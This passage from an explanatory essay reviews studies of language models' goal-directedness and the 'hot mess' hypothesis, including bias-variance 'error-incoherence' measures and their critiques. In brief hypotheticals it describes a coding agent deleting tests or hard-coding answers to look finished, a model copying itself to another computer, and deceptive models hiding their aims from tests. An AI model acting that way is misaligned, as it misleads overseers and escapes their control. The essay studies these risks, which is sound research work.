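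The researchers separately tested how well a model can measure by having it estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors like the model's and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. With four blocks of between 5 and 10 cm, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If the simulated builder's towers average 16.8 cm and the model's average 16.2 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

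The second task was to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all this with measuring.

The team, which included Rohin Shah, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell clearly short, especially when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best possible.

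The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. This trait is different from skill, since GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers that the instructions described exactly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide which towers to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

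Conversation length wasn't the main cause of the shortfall. Models sometimes do worse in long conversations, so Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves.

But managing a whole task is also an ability, so an employee who does every step well under supervision and badly alone may be unmotivated or just bad at planning. According to Everitt and colleagues, the models nearly always had the right general approach, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for the towers might not be the best. Measuring a block again takes no clever planning, especially for a model that has just written that it should. The missing measurements are therefore better explained by models not using an ability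 they have, but this explanation is less convincing where they needed the hint.

The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring for this reason is balancing the prompt's goal against another one.

The two highest-scoring models were also among the newest, but eight models from three developers are too few to show whether goal-directedness rises with capability. The results do show that a model's goal-directedness doesn't always match its capability.

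### Sensible moves on a mistaken map

A model may also fully use its abilities and still fail because it has misjudged its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move to a goal square in grids with walls, and its prompt always showed the whole grid.

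The model made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew and the walls became denser, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. It also went after useless keys. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it associates keys with progress in games. If a utility function is read as a summary of behaviour, one that puts a little value on keys would fit these results better than one that values only the goal.

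The researchers then trained probes on the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probes could reconstruct a rough map of the grid, with about 70 per cent of the squares correct. The maps showed walls poorly but placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The model's moves were optimal on these maps 82.5 per cent of the time. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. For example, if the map shows the goal too far to the left, a step to the left may be right on the map but wrong on the real grid.

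This evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can fit a faulty map by luck. About 87 per cent of the model's moves also fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent for the reconstructed maps. If the maps accurately showed the model's beliefs, one would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues answer that a map with a single position for the goal leaves out the model's uncertainty. When they accepted any of several likely positions, the moves fitted the maps better than the real grid, but accepting more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

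The researchers used a different probe to try to read the model's plan. After the model had reasoned, the probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent for a guess. It rarely predicted longer sequences correctly. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model holds some information about its future moves, mainly the next few. It is less clear whether the model uses the information that the probes read, because editing its activity changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once. The Sokoban experiments are better evidence of a plan that controls behaviour, because edits to a planned route usually sent the player along the new route.

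### The hot mess hypothesis

All three studies measure how well a model pursues a goal that somebody else chose. The usual worry about advanced AI is that it will consistently pursue a different goal. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that this may not happen, because more intelligent entities tend to be "a hot mess", meaning that a single goal explains their behaviour less well. If so, the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like a plan being carried out.

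His evidence came from a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked these entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, described partly as how well "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" explains an entity's behaviour. None of the 15 knew the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

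These rankings record people's impressions, and people know much more about a politician's contradictions than about a beetle's. Some insect behavior, such as a moth circling a lamp all night, also doesn't obviously serve a single goal.

In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein writes that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. The ratio that Everitt and colleagues measure is similar to this fraction. If total capability doubled from 10 to 20 while the fraction fell from 0.8 to 0.3, effective capability would fall from 8 to 6. Researchers have to measure whether the fraction falls as systems improve.

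### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of the hypothesis on AI systems, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the authors. They gave a model the same task about 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its individual answers spread around that average. A darts player who always hits the same spot to the left of the bullseye has only bias, and one whose darts scatter evenly around the bullseye has only variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

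error-incoherence = variance / error.

For a set of tasks, the measure is the total variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when none of the error is systematic.

Suppose that a developer replaces an old model with a new one and tests both on the same tasks:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
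| Old model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| New model | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The new model is more reliable than the old one, and its answers are more consistent, since their variance has fallen by 70 per cent. Its error-incoherence has risen from 0.75 to 0.90 only because bias² fell even more, by 90 per cent.

On programming tasks, error-incoherence can equal the success rate. Suppose a model's code passes a test in a share p of runs, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Bias² is then (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to an error of 1 − p. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. A model that passes 99 per cent of the time scores 0.99, almost the highest possible value.

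Over many tests, the ratio also depends on how the failures are distributed. Two models may each fail 10 per cent of the time overall, but if one fails the same tenth of the tests in every run, its error-incoherence is 0, while if the other fails every test in a tenth of its runs, its error-incoherence is 0.9. This difference matters to anyone who wants to fix the models.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

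Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice exams, programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every run. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, but it shows that a single answer about survival can be unreliable evidence of what a model prefers.

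In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The models were also less accurate on questions that took more reasoning. On a single test, lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence, so the way the measure is calculated doesn't explain the increase. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, with about the same accuracy.

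This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. Confusion may cause a model both to reason for longer and to answer more erratically. Another experiment in the hot mess paper fits this explanation. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. We would expect it to rise if longer reasoning itself made answers erratic.

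Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If the new model in the table averaged ten independent answers, its variance would fall to 0.009 and its error-incoherence to 0.47. Averaging doesn't help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting the wrong file.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. In the Qwen3 family, which the researchers tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 didn't show the rise on the hardest questions. These results support a weaker claim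 than the original hypothesis that more capable models are generally less coherent. They also count against the opposite claim, that greater capability steadily removes inconsistency.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by moving downhill in short steps. The largest network had about 5 million parameters, a hundred times as many as the smallest. Each trained network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so error-incoherence rose.

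The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it over a long series of steps. But the networks always took their most likely step, so the variance apparently comes from differences between starting points. For example, a network that always stopped one centimetre short of the lowest point, whichever side it came from, would on average finish at the lowest point, so this consistent error would count entirely as variance. A network can also copy an optimiser's steps without representing any objective, just as a network can imitate a chess program without scoring positions.

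### What errors reveal about goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent rather than the result of pursuing a stable goal. This inference assumes a link between bias (consistent error) and goals, which their measure doesn't establish. A model that always confuses two chemical symbols makes a consistent error without having any goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the extreme example of a rock, which is perfectly coherent by their measure.

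An agent with a consistent goal can also produce inconsistent results. Suppose a coding agent's only goal is to make its work look finished. In one run it deletes a difficult test, in another it writes the expected answer into the code, and in a third it solves the problem because that happens to be easier. Different tests fail each time, so much of the error counts as variance even though the agent's goal stays the same.

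The average can also hide a serious problem. The new model's bias² of 0.01 could come from a slight tendency towards the wrong answer on every task, or from a single task in a hundred on which the model does the same wrong thing every time. If that is the only task in which the model could copy itself to another computer, it matters little that nine tenths of its error is random. The same critic describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't coherently pursue harmful goals. The critic adds that the paper basically assumes away deceptive systems. A model that hid its aims by answering every test question correctly would have no error to analyse.

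Hägele and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that it would dominate as models improve if developers train for the wrong thing, because the other errors would shrink. A capable model would then fail consistently. Their forecast of accidents is therefore most relevant where the training objective is sound, and they present their findings as a reason for more research on badly specified goals.

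Critics also dispute the word "incoherence". A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* asked how agents could be getting more incoherent while developers compete to keep them coherent over ever longer tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR. Another replied that people were confusing two notions of coherence. In the table, the new model would complete far more long tasks than the old one and still have the higher error-incoherence, so the two claims are compatible. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", while a later version calls it "error-incoherence". The narrower name makes it clearer that the measure describes a model's mistakes, not everything it does.

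*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. If so, the figure would be less useful for forecasting, because better training might remove one kind of failure and leave another.

The paper's most useful result about goals is that many of the mistakes models made on hard exam questions differed from one run to the next. A fixed wrong aim would usually produce the same mistake each time, so this is some evidence against explaining ordinary mistakes by hidden goals. It provides little evidence about goals that would affect behaviour only in situations the tests didn't include.

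### How old the models are

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments in March and April 2025. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. Their task used at most five blocks and might no longer separate the best models. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025. Arghal and colleagues studied one model with 20 billion parameters. Zhou and Ackerman used newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, but left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.

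The age of the models matters most for the results on long tasks. Developers have since trained agents to work for much longer. This training could reduce erratic mistakes by teaching agents to check their work, or it could expose more of these mistakes by giving agents harder jobs. The coding agents in *The Hot Mess of AI* could exchange at most 250 messages with their environment and had one hour for each task, so their results can't show which effect is larger over a day's work.
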